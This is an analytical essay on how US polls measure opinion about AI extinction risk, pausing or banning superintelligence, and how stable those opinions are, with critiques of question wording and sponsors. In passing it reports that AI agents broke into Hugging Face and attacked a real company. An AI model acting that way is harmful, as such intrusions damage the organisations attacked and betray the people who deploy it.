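Politico's poll produced the figure that spread furthest. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported that 63% of Americans see at least a "moderate risk" that AI will wipe out humanity, and warned readers not to take majority opinion on this as a guide to what will happen. The 63% is the sum of three answers:

17% + 20% + 26% = 63%.

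The figure drops to 37% without the people who chose "moderate". The other polls can also be counted strictly, and Quinnipiac's can be counted loosely too. The table adds a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted in May and June, before the September warnings, and described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

| Share | Answers counted | Poll |
|---|---|---|
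| 17% | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico |
| 27% | Extinction because of AI is likely | Jain |
| 33% | High risk of extinction | ABC |
| 37% | Almost certain, or a significant risk | Politico |
| 38% | Very concerned about human survival | Quinnipiac |
| 63% | Almost certain, or a significant or moderate risk | Politico |
| 73% | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | Quinnipiac |

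In four polls, between 27% and 38% of respondents gave strong answers about the danger of extinction from AI, though one poll asked about likelihood, two about the size of the risk and one about concern. This is decent evidence that about a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, but it is less clear that they mean the same thing by their answers. A mother who thinks AI has a one in fifty chance of killing her children may well be very concerned and still call the risk moderate, because the chance is small but the harm would be terrible. Asking for a percentage would help, but Zhang and Dafoe found that people who have no idea tend to choose answers near the middle of the scale.

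Quinnipiac asked people about their concern that future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. That wording is easy to agree with, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned that it could happen. ABC's pollsters asked about extinction alongside more ordinary dangers, which may have made extinction look remote by comparison. In that poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computers and 65% saw a high risk to jobs.

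Some respondents to ABC's poll were probably expressing how they felt about AI in general instead of judging how likely each outcome was. When asked about a list of benefits, only 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, although about half of Americans use chatbots, many of them presumably for that reason. General feelings about AI may also have affected the 33% figure for extinction.

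The gap between the parties also depends on which levels of risk are counted. In Politico's poll, which grouped people by their 2024 presidential vote, 17% on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a "significant risk" produces a gap of 9 points, and also adding those who saw a "moderate" one widens it to 11. In ABC's poll, Democrats were 16 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk. The Blaze's reporter was struck by how closely the two sides agreed in Politico's poll, but he would have had less reason to say the same of ABC's.

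### Slowing, pausing and stopping

CBS reported that "very few" Americans wanted to stop AI completely, but 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. The two findings are compatible because Quinnipiac's option was temporary and applied only to powerful systems. Someone who wants to keep her chatbot but doesn't want a stronger one yet could choose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll but not in CBS's.

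Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as a separate choice, and 47% chose it. Politico's reported choices were to pause or to continue. Neither matches the view of someone who wants slower development, who may choose "pause" because it is closer, "continue" because a pause sounds drastic, or "don't know". So Politico's 48% can't measure how many people want a complete halt, and its 31% probably includes some people who want the companies to slow down.

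In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The word "temporary" may have raised support for the ban, but the survey also asked two questions about local data centres that described the ban identically. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules and 38% when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards.

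These answers can be consistent, because a voter who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, will choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other. The survey's overall results fit that ranking, since standards also beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. A single question about a ban would not have revealed it, and a campaigner on either side could have quoted only the result that suited them.

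### Safety against China

Pollsters often ask people to choose between caution and competition with other countries. In December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which didn't name China, 73% thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% thought the opposite.

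The majority for caution was no larger when the question didn't mention a foreign rival. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77% thought companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred faster progress with mistakes. Mentioning China seems to make little difference, though none of these polls tested this by leaving China out of the question for a random half of the sample.

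The cautious option was also hard to refuse in all three polls, since hardly anyone favours irresponsible development. In a 2024 survey reported in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, respondents chose between a careful approach, defined as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and being the first country to get extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, but the wording meant that both options appealed to national security.

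Many people want both to slow AI development and to stay ahead of China when pollsters do not make them choose. CBS found that most Americans wanted to slow down and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too, or if the United States started far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead. Respondents may have had either possibility in mind, or they may have answered each question without considering the other. A politician who wanted public backing for a race could quote only the finding about China.

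The AP-NORC poll gives better evidence of people's priorities, because respondents rated several government aims and could call all of them important. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

Mentioning a drawback does not always reduce support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. But a slowdown is a vague drawback, and the many people who already think AI is moving too fast may see it as a benefit. A stronger test would be to ask about standards that might delay a cancer drug by five years.

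### Questions that name the machine

Nearly all the questions so far were about AI, or at most about powerful AI. An exception was one of the AI Policy Institute's agree-or-disagree statements, that a company should have to demonstrate control over any AI cleverer than people before building it; 82% agreed. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, commissioned from Bryson Gillette, described two advanced kinds of AI in more detail. "Expert-level AI" would perform as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, without supervision. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks and improve its own abilities, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence.

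Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. But the 64% combines two policies. According to Bryson Gillette, 30% said "never", which leaves about 34% who would accept it after such proof. The 30% share the view of de Garis's Terrans, who oppose building it, but the other 34% might join his Cosmists in supporting it if a convincing safety test appeared.

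For expert-level AI, 17% said "never" and 40% wanted to wait for proof. The share saying "never" was much higher for superhuman AI, so people did notice the difference between the two. But total opposition to building them under present conditions rose only from 57% for expert-level AI to 64% for superhuman AI, which means that most of the caution already applied to expert-level AI.

The description before these questions included both the "enormous benefits" and the "extreme risks" that superhuman AI might bring. It also included the claim that many AI researchers expect superhuman AI to follow soon after expert-level AI, perhaps within weeks, but not that other researchers doubt this. That probably made superhuman AI seem nearer and harder to stop.

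Respondents accepted many of the arguments they read. For example, 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. At least 33% of the sample must have said both. People may see two sides to the matter, or they may call most reasons good when a pollster suggests them.

The same doubt applies to the policies, which people rated one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and roughly as many people supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause until AI is proven safe had 64% support. Regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause, although most software reaches the public without a regulator's approval. At least a third of the sample must therefore have supported treating AI both like medicine and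 like software. They may have meant that either would be better than the present rules, but figures like these can't show which policy people want.

A newer survey asked a blunter question and found that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. It also found that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette carried out the survey in late September. Mousicos (2026) reported the results on 30 October in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, and presents the survey as the firm's own, without the Future of Life Institute's name on it.

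The 58% is nearly twice the 30% who said "never" a year earlier. Some people may have changed their minds, and the polls sampled different populations (registered voters and all adults), but they also offered different answer choices. In 2025, people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe could say so, whereas a question that asks only about opposition leaves them to decide whether to assume that proof. The word "companies" may also have increased opposition. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and some of them might be less opposed to a public laboratory developing superintelligence.

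### When officials use the word for today's AI

Such questions work only if respondents think of a machine that does not yet exist. In October 2026, responding to criticism of the White House over data centres and AI regulation, its spokeswoman Liz Huston said that President Trump wanted America to go on leading the world in superintelligence, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. Her wording implies that superintelligence is already under way. The White House accord of September also has "Super Intelligence" in its title. Neither is an official change of name, but most people will learn the word from uses like these rather than from a definition.

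If "superintelligence" comes to mean AI in general, many people will hear a question about banning it as a question about banning ChatGPT. People who use and like chatbots would then oppose a ban they might otherwise have supported, while others who dislike present AI would support it without having thought about anything more advanced. Measured support could rise or fall, but either way it would be a poorer measure of opinion on superintelligence. Comparisons with earlier answers to the same question would also be misleading, because people would now understand the question differently.

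Party loyalty could make this worse. In ABC's poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with at most 8% of Democrats. If people come to think of superintelligence as the president's project, they may answer questions about it along party lines, as Americans did when told that Clinton wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act.

Pollsters can avoid some of this by describing superintelligence without naming it, as long as they say plainly that it doesn't exist. They should also ask people afterwards whether they think it does. Pollsters can report the opinions of those who say yes separately, since those people were answering about something they believe already exists.

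### Who paid

A sponsor's influence on a poll begins with the choice of questions. The AI Policy Institute advocates a more cautious path in AI development, according to TIME, though it describes its polling as independent. In one poll question, it described mandatory standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, and the alternative, no regulation, as putting all the responsibility on users. Only 8% chose no regulation, which is unsurprising because few people would want to be responsible for a bioweapon.

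Demand Progress (2025), an American campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, giving weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. Only 63% said yes, and 20% were unsure. The examples could have made people more likely to say yes by suggesting dangers to them, but they could also have made the question sound far-fetched, so a loaded question won't necessarily push answers in the direction its author expects.

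On the main policy question, campaign groups' polls find no more support for regulation than other polls do. In Demand Progress's survey, 76% thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and the AI Policy Institute found that 78% preferred mandatory standards to no rules. The 86% support for independent safety standards came from a university survey. Any bias from the sponsors shows more in the questions they leave out. A group that wants regulation has little reason to ask how many deaths from disease people would accept in exchange for slower AI development, while a company selling AI would have little reason to ask about anything except the harms of delay.

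Some sponsors check whether respondents find their surveys biased. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, found that any bias its respondents perceived was slight and in favour of AI, even though 71% of them had just called AI "a big threat" or "concerning". Other pollsters could easily copy this check, although respondents may not notice a slant they agree with.

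### Choosing between whole policies

A conjoint experiment can measure trade-offs without asking about them directly. People choose between invented policies whose features vary at random, and researchers work out how much each feature matters from how often people choose the policies that contain it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks of using AI at work, in policing and in war, then compared pairs of proposals for governing these uses. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, left control to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

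Proposals that aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The gaps on the other two features were only about a quarter as large. But the 56% understates how people choose when safety is at stake. If a separate coin toss had set the aim of each proposal, half the pairs would have contained two proposals with the same aim, and safety could not have decided between them. Calling p the share who chose safety in the remaining pairs,

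0.56 = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × p, so p = 0.62.

About 62% would therefore prefer safety when the two policies differed on it, compared with 76% of those who took a side in the Reuters poll. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Americans were among the keenest on safety of the seven nationalities. The conjoint question also wasn't about staying ahead of other countries. Still, a preference can look stronger when the question covers nothing else. People considering a real law would also have views on who enforces it and where.

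Every proposal regulated AI in some way and none ruled out building it, which limits what the design can show about opinion on superintelligence. Respondents rated even the less popular types of proposal above the midpoint of the scale. Lundgren and Tallberg interpret this as broad support for regulation, but a tendency to approve of any proposal shown would produce similar ratings.

A conjoint experiment on superintelligence could offer respondents a permanent ban, a delay until scientists agree it is safe, or immediate development, and vary whether China joins and how long new medicines would be delayed. The results could show how many people would stop supporting a ban if China refused to sign, though their guesses about superintelligence would be no better informed.

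### What survives a change of wording

Large majorities said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, whether or not the question offered a middle answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 74% said no. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gave people three choices, and 65% said the government had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. The middle answer may explain the 9-point difference. In ABC's October poll, about two-thirds said too little and 22% chose "about the right amount".

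The view that AI is moving too fast also persists across different wordings. Besides the 57% and 64% already mentioned, an Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A less well-known finding that also persists is that Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm by itself. CBS found this when it asked about each danger separately, and Quinnipiac found it by 52% to 33% when it made people choose between the two.

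People who fear extinction are a minority or a large majority, depending on which answers one counts. The balance between people who think AI is good for society and people who think it is bad is also unstable. The figures for stopping or banning AI are the least reliable. They range from "very few" to 63%, and seem to depend more on the alternatives offered than on the word "ban". There are too few surveys on superintelligence to say much. The two that describe it clearly both found majorities against building it under the conditions offered, but the same firm carried out both, and only one let people say what would change their minds.

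## Whether opinions on AI risk last

Suppose pollsters ask 1,000 people whether governments should ban superintelligence, and 600 say yes. Six months later they ask the same 1,000 people again. This time, 150 of the original supporters no longer support a ban, and 150 former opponents now do. Support is 60% in both polls, and a newspaper would report that opinion was steady, although 300 people, or 30% of the sample, changed their answer.

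The unchanged 60% is aggregate stability. Individual stability means that each person gives the same answer again, and in this example it is fairly poor. If people's second answers had nothing to do with their first, 48% would have switched. For a yes-or-no question with the same total both times,

share who switch = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r),

where p is the share who say yes and r is the correlation between the two sets of answers. The correlation is 1 if everyone repeats their answer and 0 if the first answer is no guide to the second. Here it is about 0.38.

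### Converse against Achen

Converse took low correlations between people's answers in different interviews as a sign of non-attitudes. On his reading, the 300 switchers were guessing. Half of those who guess at random switch sides from one interview to the next, so 600 people must have been guessing. That leaves 400 with a real view, 300 of whom want the ban.

In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen reanalysed the 1950s interviews that Converse had used and argued that most people had fairly steady attitudes, which vague questions measured badly. If a question asks about a ban on superintelligence without mentioning safety, someone who wants a ban only until it is safe might say yes in March and no in September without having changed her mind. If everyone in the example had a fixed view and the question recorded it wrongly 18% of the time, 30% would still switch answers, and true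 support for the ban would be about 66%.

The results of the two polls are therefore consistent with most people having no view, but also with everyone having one. A third interview would not help to show which is true, because both explanations predict that 55% of people would give the same answer all three times.

If Converse was right, the people who give inconsistent answers should mostly be those who know and care little about politics. Achen found that education and political interest explained little of the inconsistency. Some later researchers found that informed people do answer more consistently, so both accounts are probably partly right. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged answers to many questions on the same subject, which lets random errors cancel out, and found that opinions measured this way were far steadier than answers to single questions.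 That favours Achen's account, though averaging would also reveal a slight leaning in people who had mostly been guessing.

Superintelligence gives Achen's argument extra force, because even a thoughtful person may picture a different machine each time a pollster asks.

### What three interviews can show

Interviewing the same people three times can help to separate real changes of mind from the effects of guessing or bad questions, as the sociologist David Heise showed in 1969. He treated each answer as an underlying attitude plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the attitude. Stability is the correlation between people's underlying attitudes at two interviews.

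If r12 is the correlation between answers at the first and second interviews, and so on, then

r12 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2

r23 = reliability × stability from 2 to 3

r13 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third leaves

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13.

Suppose answers correlate at 0.50 between the first and second interviews, 0.50 between the second and third, and 0.45 between the first and third. Reliability is then 0.25 / 0.45, or 0.56, and the stability of the underlying attitude between neighbouring interviews is 0.50 / 0.56, or 0.90. The answers would look unstable even though the attitudes hardly changed, because the correlation over the whole period is barely lower than the correlation over half of it. If the correlation over the whole period were 0.25 instead, reliability would be 1 and stability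 0.50, meaning that the question measured attitudes without error and people really did change their minds.

The formula can't settle the disagreement between Converse and Achen, because it measures how much error there is, not whether the error came from the question or from people who were guessing. It also assumes that the question is equally reliable each time, and that people don't remember their last answer and repeat it. More importantly for AI, it treats temporary changes of opinion as error. If a frightening news story changes people's minds before the second interview and they have drifted back by the third, the formula can't distinguish that change from the effect of a badly worded question.

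### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed American adults about AI in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. 1,241 people took part in both rounds, or 93% of the first sample. The percentages below are based on everyone interviewed in each round, and the correlations only on people interviewed in both.

| Question | Spring | Summer | Correlation |
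|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% | 39% | 0.64 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Have heard a great deal or a lot about AI | 45% | 43% | 0.56 |
| Used AI many times or almost daily in the past month | 38% | 34% | 0.66 |

People's outlook on AI was nearly as consistent as their reports of how often they used it, and more consistent than Converse would have expected for such a new subject. If the question had been yes-or-no, with 40% on one side, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that about 17% of people switched sides. This is only a rough guide because the question had five possible answers. The 0.64 also slightly overstates consistency because it leaves out 152 of the 1,241 people. They were presumably excluded for answering "not sure" at least once, and they are the most likely to lack a settled view.

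Some of the inconsistency must be measurement error. Nobody can have heard less about AI by July than by March, yet the share who said they had heard at least "a lot" fell slightly. People probably have no fixed idea of how much "a lot" is, which is the kind of vagueness Achen had in mind.

Heise's formula can't separate reliability from stability with only two interviews. Their product is 0.64, and since neither can exceed 1, each lies between 0.64 and 1. Either about a third of the variation in answers was noise, or attitudes shifted a good deal in four months, or there was some of both.

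Opinion on data centres moved much further than opinion on AI. Among people interviewed twice, opposition rose by 12.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The correlation between people's first and second answers was also lower for data centres than for AI's effect on the country. A uniform shift would not have lowered the correlation, so people must have moved by different amounts or answered carelessly. Many were probably still learning how a data centre would affect their electricity bills.

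None of these questions mentioned extinction or superintelligence. Nobody seems to have asked the same people about either topic twice, months apart, and published how many changed their answers. Answers about superintelligence would probably be less consistent than answers about AI in general, because fewer people have thought about superintelligence.

### New samples, same questions

Most poll series on AI survey new people each time, so they can show changes in overall opinion but not in any one person's. Quinnipiac University dials random telephone numbers for each poll. Gallup also draws a new sample each year for the question reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) recruits eleven new people through Prolific every day and asks how much they agree with the statement "I support further development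 of artificial intelligence". He had 8,551 answers by the end of May 2026.

| Series | Measure | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Saad | Workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete | 20% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| Jones | Average support, from −3 to +3 | 0.99 (spring 2024), 0.46 (May 2026) |

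Americans' support for AI in Jones's series rose until 18 April 2025, give or take five weeks, and then fell by almost a full point a year. The half-point drop over the whole period understates this decline because support started below its peak. Each of the two averages in the table comes from about 330 people and, judging by how much individual answers varied, has a margin of error of about 0.18 points. That margin is several times wider than the interval Jones gives, but the drop is still too large to be due to chance.

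He concludes that AI's progress has not made Americans want a pause. His question can't show this, since a person can support further development and still want a pause. He also predicts that average support will be 0.01 in December 2026 and negative in 2027. Anyone can check this forecast against his public data.

An earlier series of his makes the fall look less dramatic. From 2020 to 2022 he asked Americans every week how much they supported or opposed developing AI. The average never fell below the neutral point in 82 weeks, and in April 2022 it was 0.48 points above it, nearly the same as the daily series in May 2026, which used a scale of the same length. The wording differs, and people's tendency to agree with statements may have raised the newer figure. Still, Americans may have become more favorable toward AI and then less so, rather than steadily turning against it.

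Answers to Quinnipiac University's question about AI in day-to-day life changed little between March and late September 2026, although in that time AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development. But people can become much more afraid of superintelligence without expecting AI to cause them more trouble in daily life. When Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September, 73% were concerned, but it reported no earlier figure for that question, so the result doesn't show whether the summer's events made people more afraid.

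Part of the earlier rise probably came from people who had held no opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good grew by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4 and the share without an opinion fell by 7. A panel survey, which questions the same people each time, would show how individuals changed their answers.

The repeated survey that comes closest to covering superintelligence is AIMS, which has tracked attitudes to AI and sentience since 2021. In 2023, 63% of its American respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, polled 1,099 people through Ipsos and another 1,510 through Prolific in late 2024, and ran a further wave in 2025. If these later waves included the question about a ban, they could show whether overall support has lasted. They probably couldn't show whether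 the same people still support it, because each wave appears to use a separate sample.

Other countries may not have followed the American trend. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%.

### How much AI matters to voters

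A person can hold the same opinion for years and never act on it. Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues, is a better guide to whether they will act than how long they have held the opinion.

AI ranks high when people rate their fears one by one. In April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears asked specifically about AI for the first time. Of 1,221 adults, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials at 61.1% and a new world war at 58%, and the fear that AI would harm the economy ranked seventh. But because people rate each fear separately, they can rate all of them highly.

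Results differ when people have to choose one issue. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters in the November 2026 midterm elections named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including AI.

AI entered the 2026 elections through data centres. Over half of voters called them a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio made them central to their campaigns. Most voters who opposed having a data centre nearby backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Either party mattered more to them than the issue, or the Republican on their ballot also opposed data centres. Voters can call any number of issues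 a "major factor", so the figure is weak evidence of how many votes data centres changed.

A few days before the election, the headline of Mousicos's article suggested that superintelligent AI could affect how Americans voted. The exit poll results on data centres don't test that, because someone may oppose a data centre over its water use and have no view on superintelligent AI.

People who tell pollsters they are worried may also do nothing because they feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told the Associated Press in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times that he feared for his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

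### Have warnings of extinction moved anyone to act?

Trippenbach and colleagues claimed in November 2025 that years of warnings about AI risk had failed to produce sustained mobilisation. They pointed out that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after hundreds of experts signed a public statement about the risk in 2023. In their surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They suggested this was because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble caring about a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

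Their test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, is only indirect evidence of what would move people to act. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, fifteen times. Extinction came last overall, but the method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six would lead people to protest. The test also didn't measure whether anyone went on to sign a petition or call a politician. The focus groups complicate the advice to talk about jobs, since people who feared for their work rarely saw it as a political matter and tended to think that retraining was up to them.

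Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public concern about AI, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. People who work on campaigns have an interest in finding that a cause needs a different campaign. But the authors take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

Events in 2026 made part of their argument out of date. They had found no strong evidence that fear of widespread existential risk was growing, but by the summer the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction had risen to 34% in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. The danger also became less abstract after AI agents attacked a real company, and the warnings now came from people who run AI companies.

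Mobilisation is harder to demonstrate than awareness. The clearest mobilisation in the elections was over data centres, and opposition to those had already jumped by July, before the September warnings. When Jones asked people to explain their level of support for AI, the odds that they mentioned water or electricity grew about sixfold with each year of his survey. This fits the advice to start from things people can see. A lasting movement against superintelligence could still grow out of the autumn of 2026, but two months is too short a period to show that anything has lasted.

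### If the parties take sides

Many opinions on AI could change quickly if party leaders took positions on it. In a 2017 experiment, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that President Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many followed him in either direction, especially those who knew little about politics.

Opinion on AI might divide along party lines, as opinion on global warming did. In 1997, about half of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, after a decade in which the parties had moved apart on the subject, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans said so.

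The evidence on AI is mixed so far. In Jones's series, Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after they won the presidency and both houses of Congress. He suggests that people may trust a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government. He also mentions Elon Musk's association with AI and the technology's growing commercial importance as possible explanations, but his data can't separate the three.

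Opinion on regulation has not followed that pattern. The table shows the Annenberg Public Policy Center's results by party.

| Opinion | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% |

Both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap between them did not widen. Republicans did not become more content with light-touch regulation, even though their president favoured it. But the second round of interviews ended in July, before the arguments in September made Trump's opposition to slowing AI much better known. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

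Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) presents AI regulation as less polarised than other issues. Asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled it better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue tested, but it is still very large and probably reflects opinions of Trump and Harris more than opinions of AI. The AP-NORC poll is better evidence that party lines are not yet fixed, because few people thought either party had an advantage on the subject. On Zaller's account, a clear signal from party leaders could shift opinion most while party lines are unsettled.

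### Personal benefit

Opinion could also soften as more people find AI useful. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Heavy users may have liked AI to begin with, so the gap doesn't show that using it changed their minds.

Even among those heavy users, 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 60% opposed a new data centre nearby. They seem to judge how useful AI is to them separately from how much its makers should be allowed to do. Use of AI can also fall. The share using it almost every day dropped from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer, perhaps because schools and universities were on holiday.

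A person who loses her job to AI would feel its effects more strongly than one who saves an hour a week with it. More workers now worry about losing their jobs this way, which suggests that personal experience could just as easily harden opinion as soften it.

### After a disaster

A visible disaster can make an issue the public's top concern, but it may not stay there. A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem. By August 2026 less than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Americans still thought terrorism was bad, but the issue was no longer salient to them. A poll on only whether terrorism was bad would have missed this change.

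Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist had a rare chance to survey the same people before and after a disaster. They had questioned 790 people in Switzerland about nuclear power five months before the Fukushima accident of 2011, and they questioned them again just afterwards. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust in the people running it both fell, but respondents' trust before the accident still strongly predicted their trust afterwards.

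A serious AI accident might have a similar effect. People who already distrusted AI companies would see it as proof that they were right, while those who trusted the companies might blame one careless firm. The Swiss participants knew what a nuclear power station was and had lived near several for decades. People have less knowledge and experience on which to base their views of superintelligence, so an accident could change those views more, and they could shift back after a year without another.

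### When the coverage stops

Persuasion usually fades, but how quickly varies a great deal. During Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomised when and where Perry's television advertisements ran. The advertisements had a large effect on support for him, but it was almost entirely gone about a week later. The effect of newspaper opinion pieces lasted longer in experiments that Alexander Coppock and his colleagues published in 2018. Part of it wore off, but a good deal remained after a month. In 2024, Thomas Costello and his colleagues had people argue with an AI chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed in. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later.

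The pattern suggests that people keep an opinion longer if they had to think about the reasons for it, although these studies covered different subjects and can't prove that. If it holds for AI, opinions formed from a short clip of a worried Stephen Hawking should fade faster than those formed during an evening of argument. Nobody has measured this, because neither Georgiadis's participants nor Soares's Harvard audience has answered the question again.

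Repeated coverage can make a fading effect look permanent. Suppose that one alarming story a week adds 2 points to the share of people who fear extinction, and that half of whatever has built up wears off before the next story. The total effect soon levels off at

2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 points

just after each story. Monthly polls would show the same 4 points each time, and pollsters would call the rise stable. If the stories stopped, only a quarter of a point would be left four weeks later.

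The polls of September and October 2026 all took place during heavy coverage of AI, so they can't show whether people's opinions would last without it. Pollsters could find out by interviewing the same people again if coverage falls.

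## What polls can tell policymakers about superintelligence

Politicians began quoting polls on superintelligence before anyone had checked whether the opinions would last. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Six days later, Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters in which 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, according to *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams.

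### What the 68% supported

Sanders did not introduce the bill in the Senate until two weeks later, so respondents could have known little about it beyond the pollsters' description, which Common Dreams does not print. The details might have changed some answers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that much computing. Some people who supported pausing "advanced AI" may not have expected the pause to stop changes to chatbots they already used.

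The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. According to the bill summary in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the definition includes AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is closer to "expert-level AI" in the Future of Life Institute's survey than to "superhuman AI". In that survey, 17% of respondents wanted expert-level AI never to be developed, compared with 30% for superhuman AI.

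As Common Dreams describes the question, it covered the pause and the ban together, so the 68% doesn't show how many people would support either one alone. Some of the 68% might have preferred mandatory safety standards, which easily beat a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

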